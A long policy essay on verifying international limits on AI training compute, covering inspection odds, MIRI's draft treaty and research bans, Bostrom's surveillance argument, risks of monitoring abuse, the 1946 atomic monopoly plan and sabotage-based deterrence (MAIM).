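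This is one of the more encouraging results, because spreading a run across more sites gives inspectors more chances to find it, and finishing sooner takes more sites. But smaller runs are harder to find. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs only 13 sites, and finding one takes about 24,000 inspections a year. Better training methods also make runs harder to find. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, the 130 sites shrink to 22 after one year and four after two. By the same calculation, inspectors would need about 15,000 visits a year after one year and 62,000 after two, nearly all of them to innocent businesses. These figures assume that every visit to the right building finds the chips.

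MIRI expects whistleblowers to expose a dispersed network, because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites. That is plausible for a run of 10²⁷ operations, which Parshall estimates would take nearly 34,000 of the smallest sites if each stayed within a proposed treaty's memory limit. For 10²⁶ operations, the estimate is about 300 sites, or 130 if the operator adds memory. One or two full-time technicians could keep 130 sites running, though electricians and the host businesses' staff might also notice the equipment.

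### Challenge inspections

Remote methods can usually only raise a suspicion that a building contains AI chips. Someone generally has to go inside to confirm it, so a regime that has otherwise avoided intrusion has to accept some here.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state can request an inspection by naming a site and giving its reasons. The OPCW's executive council has 12 hours to block a frivolous or abusive request by a three-quarters majority. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country. After they arrive, it has up to 108 hours to let them inside the site's perimeter, though they can monitor the exits in the meantime.

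A delay of 108 hours would matter less for chips than for model weights. To empty a hall of 29,000 chips, the operator would have to move more than 3,600 servers past the people watching the gate. But someone could erase the model or carry it out on a portable drive, so inspectors might prove that a secret data center existed without finding out what the operator had trained there. At a site with 16 chips, the operator could also remove the hardware in a van.

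States have good reasons not to request such inspections. The accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site. If inspectors find nothing, the accusation looks foolish or malicious, and the accused can demand an inspection in return. The IAEA's equivalent is the special inspection. In February 1993 the agency requested access to two sites in North Korea, which refused and announced the following month that it would leave the NPT.

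Baker reports that the IAEA investigates suspect sites much more often under the Additional Protocol, where the political bar for doing so is much lower. Visits seem easier to accept when they are routine. Baker and colleagues note that a regime could presume any state that refuses to cooperate has broken the rules. This would discourage stalling, but it would have led to the wrong conclusion about Iraq's obstruction in the 1990s.

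Andersson Sundén and colleagues favor automatic triggers, which would prompt a visit without anyone having to make an accusation. Parshall suggests flagging buildings whose electricity use is unusually constant. How many visits this would cause is very uncertain. Among American buildings that average more than 50 kilowatts, 6 of 796 had such a constant load in one set of measurements, compared with about 7.5 of 492,000 in a national model. Across all 492,000 buildings, those rates would mean anywhere from about 8 to about 3,700 visits.

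Evaders could also learn the threshold that triggers a visit and stay just below it. Random visits avoid that problem. MIRI would let the United States and China make these as well as visits based on suspicion. A yearly quota of visits that each side could use without giving reasons might work better. Neither government would have to reveal its sources, and a visit would no longer amount to an accusation.

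Military sites are the hardest case. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) finds that at least 88 of 856 organizations involved in building China's AI data centers have documented ties to the army, the defense industry or organizations under American sanctions. It also reports that large new data centers serve military uses. Exempting military bases from an agreement would give a government an obvious place for a secret cluster, but inspectors allowed into them might learn enough to help an attacker. Coe and Vaynman expect a deal to fail when inspections would reveal that much.

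There is some precedent for including military bases, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were and accepted inspections. Inspectors could perhaps look only at a base's power supply and cooling, with everything else covered. They could then probably rule out a 50-megawatt cluster, but not a 1-megawatt one.

### Three inspections or seven

Measurements can't determine how much certainty is enough. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a complete ban on nuclear tests in early 1963. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two governments discussed inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical expert. The talks failed, and the treaty they signed later that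 year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

Daley expects a similar cycle in disputes over AI. Governments that fear spying restrict access, the restrictions leave doubts, and domestic opponents use those doubts to demand more access. Better sensors may not help, because the analysis that finds a hidden cluster can also reveal secrets about permitted work. Opponents of the test ban argued that a country could muffle an explosion in a huge underground cavity, which was physically possible, though nobody knew how practical it was. Opponents of an AI agreement could similarly argue that a country might hide a data center inside a mountain.

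The nuclear record gives some support to the optimists. Baker finds that the strongest verification systems have had no known major failures and have detected every known attempt at a serious violation. But there were only a few such attempts, and an undiscovered violation would not be in the record. The strong systems also followed weaker ones, some of which had missed secret programs. Governments had time to learn from Iraq because it had not yet built a bomb. With AI, Daley warns, a regime that detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

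Inspectors may not need to prove that nothing is hidden, so long as they can make hiding it a bad bet. Parshall uses a standard result from the theory of inspections, by which a rational government cheats only if:

chance of detection < gain / (gain + penalty)

An 87 percent chance of detection deters cheating unless the gain is more than about 6.7 times the penalty. At 71 percent, the limit is about 2.4 times the penalty, and at 50 percent it equals the penalty. None of these odds would do much to deter a government that expected a secret model to win a war.

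Daley and the optimists disagree less than it first appears. Daley proposes an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs, and regards such runs as reasonably visible for now. That agreement could tolerate a few thousand secret chips, since they won't be enough to overtake a rival with millions. Containing a fixed capability is much harder, because a single developer reaching it anywhere may be enough for containment to fail. Within two years, the search might have to include every building with a cooling system the size of a hotel's.

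## When controls reach small computers, researchers and ordinary users

Searching every building with a hotel-sized cooling system would mostly inconvenience businesses. As a dangerous capability needs less computing, the search eventually reaches people at home. The number of AI chips in the world gives a rough idea of when that would happen. There are about 4.5 million besides those that Epoch AI traced to particular companies, so a rule for anyone with more than 1,000 chips can cover at most 4,500 of these other owners.

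Owners with fewer chips are also harder to find. In the MIRI draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect clusters of 100,000 chips to be easy to find and clusters of 10,000 to be fairly easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

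| Rule applies above | Most other owners it could cover | Likely owners at this size | Finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | 45 | Large AI developers and cloud companies | Easy |
| 10,000 chips | 450 | Smaller cloud companies, national laboratories | Fairly easy |
| 1,000 chips | 4,500 | Banks, large research universities | Unclear |
| 100 chips | 45,000 | Mid-sized companies, universities | Difficult |
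| 16 chips | 280,000 | Start-ups, hospitals, university departments | Harder still |
| One gaming card | Tens of millions | Households | No working method |

The true numbers are probably much lower, since one company with 50,000 chips holds about as many as 3,000 owners with 16 each. The last row is a rough guess based on how many people own gaming computers. Still, the table suggests that a regime would cover more than a few companies once its threshold fell to around 1,000 chips, and would start to reach individuals below 16.

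Few proposals extend controls to small computers. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude gaming cards and ordinary processors from their study and do not examine whether anyone could use them to break an agreement. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list limits on gaming card sales and monitoring of some home hardware as options, but give them the lowest readiness rating, which means that no working prototype exists. They rate tracking key researchers as ready now. A government that wants to act quickly may therefore find it easier to monitor researchers than gaming cards.

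### A draft treaty with a limit of 16 chips

MIRI's draft sets its limit just above the point where individuals come in. Its aim is to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues think making such AI safe could take decades, and want the agreement to last as long as that takes. The United States and China would lead it and press other countries to join. The main limits are:

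- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- A developer that wants to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ must show its code and data, use only approved methods, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Training below 10²² operations needs no approval.
- Nobody may train an existing model further with more than 10²³ operations.
- Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared, monitored facility within 120 days.

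Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They chose 10²⁴ operations because it was slightly below what near-frontier models used in August 2025, which left a margin for better methods. Hobbyists wouldn't cross 10²² by accident. A set of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own one. Even under optimistic assumptions, that set would take a week to reach 10²² and two years to reach 10²⁴.

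They admit that a limit of 16 would be hard to enforce and might have to fall to 8. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that 16 is already twice the level the book calls clearly safe.

The draft also makes exceptions. Its technical body could allow larger training runs for self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests. People could keep using existing models. Someone who owns a small number of chips might have to move them into a larger data center but could keep using them remotely, much as cloud customers do. Military and intelligence sites could get less invasive checks.

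Better training methods have probably already used up the margin allowed for them. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, a training run of 10²⁴ operations today matches one of 6 × 10²⁴ a year ago, which is more than it took to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

The draft is also much better at controlling training than use. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to hold two copies of Amazon's Ergo. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a dangerous model already existed, governments would need more invasive controls on running it. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on their draft, would extend monitoring even to small clusters if they could run a catastrophically dangerous model. A limit of 16 chips is therefore too high for a dangerous model whose weights are already public.

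### Banning research to protect the limit

The 16-chip limit can't last if training methods keep improving. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, a single H100 could do the work of today's 16 in about two and a half years, or in about 19 months at a sixfold rate. Gaming computers would follow. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and say that it is "certainly not morally desirable" to try, so they propose banning some research instead.

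Another worry is that the compute needed for AI could fall suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut it by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips.

The ban would cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. Officials would class each topic as "controlled" or "banned". Researchers could work on controlled topics under supervision, but nobody could fund, teach or publish banned work. Research on medicine, climate or robots for specific tasks would stay unrestricted as long as it didn't advance AI's general abilities.

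To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. The version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would also monitor researchers' whereabouts. The number of people affected depends on whom the officials consider important. Scher and colleagues estimate that hundreds of people are critical to frontier development, about 5,000 are technical staff at leading companies, and about 70,000 attend top AI conferences. Tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI.

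Interviewing 5,000 people once a year would take about 20 interviews each working day, and interviewing 70,000 would take about 280. Either is feasible, but would intrude on people far more personally than the IAEA does, because the IAEA tracks uranium rather than where physicists live. Interviews might also miss the most important cases. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could develop a new approach unnoticed. Interviews also wouldn't reveal research done by AI models, which Scher and colleagues expect to be harder to verify than training.

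The draft lets a researcher's own government sit in on the interview to prevent misconduct. A researcher would be very unlikely to report a secret government project in front of an official, so the draft's separate whistleblower channels and offers of asylum matter a good deal.

A partly effective ban would gain little time. If it halved the pace of progress, so that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.4 a year instead of 6, one H100 would match today's 16 after about three years. Keeping the limit at 16 for 30 years would require training efficiency to improve by less than 10 percent a year.

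### The draft and the IAEA compared

| | IAEA safeguards | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Civilian nuclear industry | Owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents, chip factories, AI researchers |
| What they disclose | Material accounts and plant layouts, which the agency keeps confidential | Chip registers every 90 days, plus code and data for medium-sized training runs; Washington and Beijing receive everything |
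| Entry | About 11 days a year per location on average | Inspectors at declared sites; up to 20 challenge inspections per country each year, with access within 24 hours |
| Continuity | Cameras and seals between visits | Continuous checks on how declared chips are used |
| Power to forbid | None | Can refuse or pause training and have chips switched off |
| People affected | Plant operators and their staff | At most a few hundred thousand owners, and thousands of researchers or more |

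The draft is more intrusive on all six counts. It also has a larger goal, which is to stop a whole field from advancing, whereas the IAEA only confirms that an industry stays peaceful. Parts of the draft have domestic precedents, such as the two resident inspectors that the American nuclear regulator keeps at every commercial power plant. People who only talk to a chatbot would notice little difference, because AI companies already monitor their customers.

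The two versions of the draft differ most in who sees the data. The version by Scher and colleagues gives the American and Chinese governments everything the technical body learns. The companion version has a council of 15 countries, and its agency keeps details of declared training runs to itself unless it finds a violation. This arrangement would be much less useful to a spy, but the two governments would have to trust the agency's judgment.

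### Secrets about bombs and codes

Governments have restricted research before, with mixed results. In the 1930s the physicist Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction, urged colleagues not to publish work on it. The US government later kept its bomb project strictly secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen working alone. The rule is still in force 80 years later, though Congress relaxed it in 1954 to allow a civilian nuclear industry.

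Secrecy didn't keep the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in 1949. Spies helped, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom reports in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the Soviet effort would have succeeded within another year or two without them. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, probably mostly because plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to make. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the secrecy rule it had relied on violates free speech.

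Cryptography, the science of secret codes, depended on no such scarce material. In 1954 the United States classed it as a munition, like tanks and missiles, and required a license to export it. Over the next two decades the government kept a near-monopoly on the best methods. In 1976 academics published a way for two strangers to exchange secret messages, and a practical version followed in 1978. In the early 1990s the programmer Phil Zimmermann put a free encryption program on the internet.

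In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip as a compromise. It would encrypt calls but let the police listen with a court order. Companies and civil liberties groups objected, and the government abandoned it in 1996. That year a federal court in California ruled that source code is speech. The government lifted most of the remaining export restrictions on encryption in 2000. The restrictions had lasted 46 years, but for the second half they mainly made American companies sell weaker products abroad.

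AI research resembles both nuclear weapons research and cryptography. Controlling large data centers would slow the search for better training methods, much as controlling uranium slowed bomb-making. But once someone has found a method, it spreads like an encryption program. A censor would also find it harder to recognize than a nuclear secret such as the critical mass of plutonium, because the same change to a training algorithm may improve both a medical model and a dangerous one.

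### Renting chips under a real name

A person who wants 16 chips for a month will probably rent them. Requiring cloud companies to check the identity of their larger customers could cover many of these people without home inspections. The check reveals a name and the amount of computing rented, which is much less information than a filter on an AI model processes. It doesn't show what the customer did with the chips.

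The burden of checks depends on how much computing triggers them. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, a run of 10²⁴ operations costs about $2.1 million. Few hobbyists spend that much, and companies that do are used to signing contracts. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, the same capability costs $58,000 after two years and $1,600 after four, when checks on it would cover students.

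Running a model is cheaper still. Eight H100s, enough for one copy of Ergo, would cost $24 an hour at the same price. No spending limit could distinguish a would-be poisoner from a start-up testing a product, so the check would have to cover every customer.

Customers can also split their purchases. Ten rentals of $200,000 from ten companies would each look modest, and only a shared record of customers would reveal the total. That record would be far more sensitive than any one company's files. Customers can also use false identities, and Anthropic reported roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Identity checks therefore seem most useful for large rentals, where a front company has to explain where its money comes from.

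MIRI's draft relies less on customers' names because inspectors would monitor the rented chips. Scher and colleagues add that members could also bar customers in countries outside the agreement from renting chips or using AI models remotely.

### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

If dangerous work could happen on any computer, a government might conclude that it had to watch everyone. Bostrom's 2019 paper makes the best-known argument for that view. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

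Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless policing and global governance become much stronger. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

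The argument for surveillance starts from the possibility of a technology that makes mass destruction easy. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Nobody has shown that AI will make anything comparable, though Toner expresses much the same worry with the example of a bomb that needs less uranium each year.

It also needs people who would use such a technology. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would do so whatever the punishment, which is at least 8,000 people worldwide. That is a guess, and many of them might never act. But if one attack can destroy a city, even a small fraction of them is too many.

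Such controls are justified only if milder measures would fail. Bostrom argues that someone will rediscover any secret, that nobody can remove glass and metal from circulation, and that threats don't deter people who are willing to die. Even persuading half of the potential attackers to give up would cut the risk by only 5 to 10 percent. Suppose devastating civilization takes between one and a million attackers, with each factor of ten equally likely. Halving the number of attackers helps only if the number needed falls between the old total and the new one. That range covers 0.3 of the six factors of ten, which gives a 5 percent chance.

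The remaining option is to stop people in the act, which requires surveillance. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI scans the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. If the tag cost $140 per person a year, watching everybody would cost less than 1 percent of world output. Errors would be a larger problem. If the system wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each year, it would flag 800,000 innocent people, a hundred for each of the 8,000 potential attackers.

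Finally, surveillance would have to be global, because plotters could move to any state that refused to watch its citizens. Somebody would have to be able to force that state to comply. Bostrom concludes that surveillance and global governance together would protect against most such technologies. He counts this as one reason in their favor and says explicitly that he is not judging whether it outweighs the dangers.

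### Watching things, asking less or living with the risk

In *Surveil things, not people*, Christiano (2018) similarly fears that one person's share of the world's resources could become enough to destroy the world, but would monitor the resources instead of people. Bostrom also thinks this could offer partial protection. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own a DNA synthesis machine. For biological weapons, this approach looks much better than monitoring computers, because an attacker with perfect instructions still needs a pathogen. It would do nothing against hacking, which needs no special materials.

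Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), asks how to minimize the harm from both destructive technology and pervasive surveillance, and notes that hardly anyone has explored this in depth. For AI, the questions have partial answers:

- *Could a dangerous technology spread purely by people sharing information?* Model weights come close. They still need a computer, so watching chips helps until ordinary computers are good enough.
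- *Could monitoring detect one key fact, such as whether someone is building a bomb, and record nothing else?* Structured transparency might achieve this in a data center, but on a home computer the authorities would have to control the whole machine.
- *Could citizens confirm that nobody was watching more than the government claimed?* They could if experts they trusted were able to read the program and check that every machine ran that version. This is the same problem that rival states have with each other's chips, except that a citizen has much less bargaining power.
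- *Could such a system prevent abuses, such as selective enforcement of unjust laws?* Only if officials couldn't change what it looks for.
- *Would it satisfy people's wish for privacy and their legal right to it?* A yes-or-no answer reveals little, but some people would object to any official program in their home, and courts might agree with them.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is more hopeful about monitoring that reveals little. Nielsen proposes research on "provably beneficial surveillance", which would carry very strong guarantees that it protects people's freedoms while detecting catastrophic threats. Apple knows far more about its customers than the East German secret police knew about most citizens, yet seems to have done them much less harm. Nielsen also points out that most surveillance has had little outside oversight and no competition, so there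 should be easy improvements.

That is encouraging as a research agenda, but Nielsen offers no design. Apple's record is also weak evidence about governments, because Apple can't arrest anyone and its customers can buy another phone.

The remaining option is to accept some risk. Nielsen calls the opposite of Bostrom's view the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that a technology that makes the end of civilization nearly inevitable is extremely unlikely. Someone who finds this plausible has good reason to refuse the Panopticon even if the risk isn't zero, as long as it isn't large. A 1 percent chance of the devastation Bostrom defines would mean about 12 million deaths on average.

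MIRI's researchers accept some of this risk too, despite their alarm about AI. Their draft leaves smaller groups of chips unmonitored, and Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt consumer computers unless advanced models have already spread or dangerous work needs very little compute. They argue for acting early partly because governments that wait would need much more invasive measures.

### How monitoring powers get abused

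Any government that wanted to punish its critics could use records of who trains models, rents chips or works on sensitive research. Bostrom warns that surveillance could help despots protect themselves from rebellion, and that people become more guarded when they think everything is on the record. Democracies have abused surveillance too. In the 1960s the FBI wiretapped Martin Luther King Jr., officially to look for communist influence, and used what it collected to try to discredit him. In response to this and similar abuses, Congress passed a law in 1978 that requires court approval for most national security wiretaps inside the United States.

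A similar rule could apply to compute. Cloud companies would keep the identity records and delete them after a fixed time, and officials would need a court order to look up a named customer. An independent body would review the log of every search. Monitored researchers should be able to see their files and appeal, since a wrong entry could end a career.

Monitoring also tends to grow beyond its original purpose. Singapore's government promised in 2020 to use data from its Covid contact-tracing program only to trace contacts. In January 2021 it disclosed that the police could use the data in criminal investigations, and parliament then limited this to serious crimes. A program that searches home computers for a prohibited AI model would be even easier to repurpose, because one update could make it search for a banned book.

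The law could bar prosecutors from using what the program finds in any other kind of case, and make the system expire unless the legislature renews it. It could also require several bodies, including one that defends civil liberties, to sign each update before any computer accepts it. MIRI's draft has weaker checks, since its director-general could lower the chip limit or widen the research ban immediately, for up to 30 days, without the council's approval. Some power like this seems necessary because a single discovery can make a threshold obsolete, but a court should be able to review how the director-general uses it.

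Exemptions create a different danger, because the draft could allow lighter checks at military and intelligence data centers. The two governments with the most advanced AI would also approve everyone else's training. If one of them used an exempt site to train a stronger model, it would have a capability that the agreement denied to all possible rivals, including its own citizens. The draft does require some verification at these sites, but it would be safer to apply the same training limits there, give every exemption an end date and require other countries' consent. The companion version partly does this by requiring two-thirds of its 15-member council to approve exceptions for larger training runs.

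Scher and colleagues reply that doing nothing carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule than their proposed agreement does, because whoever built a superintelligence they could control might gain unrivaled power. They expect that perhaps one to ten people would hold that control. To limit abuse of the agreement, they suggest narrow powers, transparency and oversight shared by several countries. Their reply is strong if superintelligence is near and the agreement would stop it. It is a much weaker justification for watching home computers for a model that helps criminals, since such a model wouldn't let anyone rule the world.

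All these safeguards depend on courts and legislatures that can overrule the government. China, which would run half of the draft's inspections, has no independent courts, and other countries could lose theirs during an agreement meant to last decades. If nobody can enforce limits on how data is used, the only dependable protection is not to collect it.

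## Monopoly, deterrence and resilience as substitutes for inspection

A government that has less need to know what people are doing can collect less information about them. Three approaches would reduce the need for inspection, though each has drawbacks. States could give the most dangerous work to a single international body, so that nobody else had a legitimate reason to do it. They could threaten to sabotage any rival project that went too far. Or they could accept that a capability will spread, and use the time before it does to make attacks less harmful.

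### The 1946 plan for an atomic monopoly

The idea of a monopoly dates from the first months of the nuclear age. In January 1946 a US State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, chaired the group, which included Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb. Their report is known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

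Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) tried to design an inspection system and gave up, according to their *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. They concluded unanimously that inspection alone could not provide security if each nation ran its own atomic program and merely promised not to build bombs.

Inspection was hard partly because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what the operator intended. They would also have to know as much as the operator, because nobody can search for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. But Barnard and colleagues expected good scientists to avoid a job that was mostly auditing and looking for signs of bad faith.

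The inspections would also have been very intrusive. By one estimate, a single gaseous diffusion plant for enriching uranium would have needed 300 inspectors, about eight times as many as the IAEA now has in the field worldwide on an average day. Inspectors would have questioned people regardless of rank and kept track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. Rivalry would also have made cheating more likely, since a nation that suspected its neighbor of building a bomb would have had a strong reason to build one itself.

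Barnard and colleagues proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations take over the dangerous work from nations. It would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and do all research on atomic explosives. Nations and companies could still do safer work, such as medical research with radioactive tracers, and could run power reactors under license with fuel that the authority had treated to make it hard to use in a bomb.

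Inspectors would then no longer have to judge anyone's intentions. If only the authority may mine uranium, any other uranium mine breaks the rules. The authority's engineers would also learn a good deal about each country's nuclear industry by working there. The plan still required some inspection. Geologists would need access to any region that might contain uranium, and the authority could ask an international court to request access to a suspicious site.

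The authority would have had no army to protect its plants from their host countries. Barnard and colleagues therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one country seized those on its soil, the others would still have similar ones.

The whole plan depended on nobody being able to make a bomb without uranium. Barnard and colleagues noted that the problem would be far harder if atomic energy could come from clay, iron or some other common material.

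### Why Moscow refused

The financier Bernard Baruch added penalties to the plan and presented it to the United Nations in June 1946. The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts that he wanted violators to face "immediate and certain" punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would have given up its own bombs only once the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build one.

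The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the opposite order, with a ban on nuclear weapons first and measures to enforce it afterward. He also refused to give up the veto. Neither side changed its position over the next six months. When the UN's atomic energy commission voted at the end of December, ten members supported the plan and two, the Soviet Union and Poland, abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked it.

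Better terms probably wouldn't have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, says he began a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for international inspectors, but they would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman wouldn't either.

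The IAEA has since inspected national nuclear programs with far fewer people than Barnard and colleagues thought necessary. But most of the countries it inspects don't want a bomb badly enough to risk discovery, and the great powers kept their weapons. The claim that inspection can't restrain determined rivals has therefore never been properly tested.

### One body for advanced AI

Emery-Xu and colleagues would reconsider a monopoly for AI powerful enough to transform an economy or a war. An international body would control the supply of advanced chips and might also keep the best training methods secret, so that nobody could build such a system without it. A monopoly might also arise through scale if, for example, the United States and the European Union pooled their resources and got so far ahead that even other great powers couldn't catch up.

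An AI monopoly would simplify inspection in much the same way as the uranium plan. If a treaty only limits training, states keep their large data centers, and inspectors must check whether each run follows the rules. Under a monopoly, no state would have enough chips for a large training run, so inspectors could count chips and would not need most of the logs, network taps and re-runs.

They would still have to count chips everywhere, however, and the number needed for a dangerous training run keeps falling. If it falls far enough, the necessary hardware would be common, unlike uranium, and a monopoly that began with a few giant data centers would have to take over machines belonging to banks and universities, or watch them closely.

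A large head start doesn't solve this problem, because older capabilities stay dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a monopoly at the frontier would not be enough if even modest AI lets rogue actors develop powerful biological weapons, which they consider likely. The world would then need some form of global verification.

Member states would also give up a great deal of control. Barnard and colleagues expected about half of all atomic power to remain under the states' authority. An AI monopoly could affect nearly every industry, and a government that was outvoted might lose access to AI its hospitals relied on. When the US government's order made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, customers could switch to a competitor. A monopoly's customers would have no other supplier, and one organization would process all their requests.

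Sharing the work would also spread knowledge of how to do it. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to negotiate the atomic plan could shorten a capable country's five-year bomb program by as much as a year. Researchers at an AI monopoly could similarly take its training methods home.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also worry that the body might seize power, or that a few states might capture it and shut the others out. One remedy would be to require cryptographic keys from several governments before any training run could start. The United States and China might each be more willing to let the other hold a key to a shared facility than a key to its own networks. A cruder remedy would be to build the data centers somewhere vulnerable, so that any major power could credibly threaten to destroy them.

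### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on a similar threat, but against national projects. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which the fear of nuclear retaliation keeps each side from attacking. They describe MAIM as a situation that may soon exist between major powers, and suggest ways to make it more stable. The argument runs roughly as follows:

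1. A state that alone had superintelligence might develop weapons that let it dominate everyone else, perhaps even those with nuclear arms.
2. Its rivals couldn't trust it to hold back, so they would rather sabotage the project than let it succeed.
3. They have the means to do so, because leading AI projects depend on large data centers, fragile supply chains and companies with weak security.
4. Each state knows this, and therefore avoids the most threatening kinds of AI development or negotiates limits on them.

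Sabotage would escalate in steps, from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centers, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. This would give the other side several chances to back down. Hendrycks's main example of work that should trigger sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without people.

MAIM can begin without inspectors or a treaty because states already spy on each other, but spying is intrusive. IAEA inspectors come by agreement, see a limited set of things and can only report on them, while spies take whatever they can get and their government may then break the machines.

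### Visibility, attribution and escalation

Deterrence works only if a state can tell when its rival has gone too far. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually and possibly in secret. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that a developer could automate its research bit by bit, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that MAIM could become unstable because rivals observe each other poorly.

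Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't detect without those inspections.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja also say most projections put months or years between an intelligence recursion and superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. And they think deterrence can work without precise limits. For example, nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the US government has never specified exactly which attacks would bring a nuclear response.

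The power grid isn't a very good comparison, because everyone notices a blackout but a secret research program may go unnoticed. AI projects may also be getting easier to hide. A site able to train most of the Claude models released in 2026 would need only about 47 megawatts, and a determined government might be able to disguise or bury it, although Hendrycks and Khoja assume that frontier data centers are too large and hot to put underground easily.

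Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that a state could tell who had attacked it, since advanced AI could imitate another country's hackers. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it must know who attacked, whereas under MAIM, states threaten to disrupt a project before it succeeds. A developer who expects sabotage has reason to hold back, no matter who would carry it out. This answers the objection about deterrence, but the victim of sabotage might still blame the wrong country and retaliate against it.

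Even successful sabotage may only slow a project down. MIRI notes that developers can restart training from the last good copy of a model. It adds that Stuxnet, a computer worm designed to wreck centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. The political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND also ask why the threat of sabotage would make a state stop, since it would lose the program either way.

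A simple calculation illustrates their point. Suppose sabotage stops a project with probability s, that success is worth G, and that failure costs c more than never having tried. Continuing is worthwhile if:

(1 − s) × G > s × c

Even if sabotage works 90 percent of the time, the project is worthwhile if success is worth more than nine times the cost of failure. A state that stood to lose $100 billion would continue for a prize worth more than $900 billion, or about 3 percent of annual US economic output, and world domination would presumably be worth more than that.

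Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down. If it also refused to negotiate, other states would know its intentions and could justify stronger action. In the formula, those states would raise c by threatening more than the project itself.

Raising c also raises the risk of war. Wildeford and Delaney recall that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of such a response. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the bid for dominance the real aggression, and expect sabotage to become more acceptable under international norms as governments understand the stakes.

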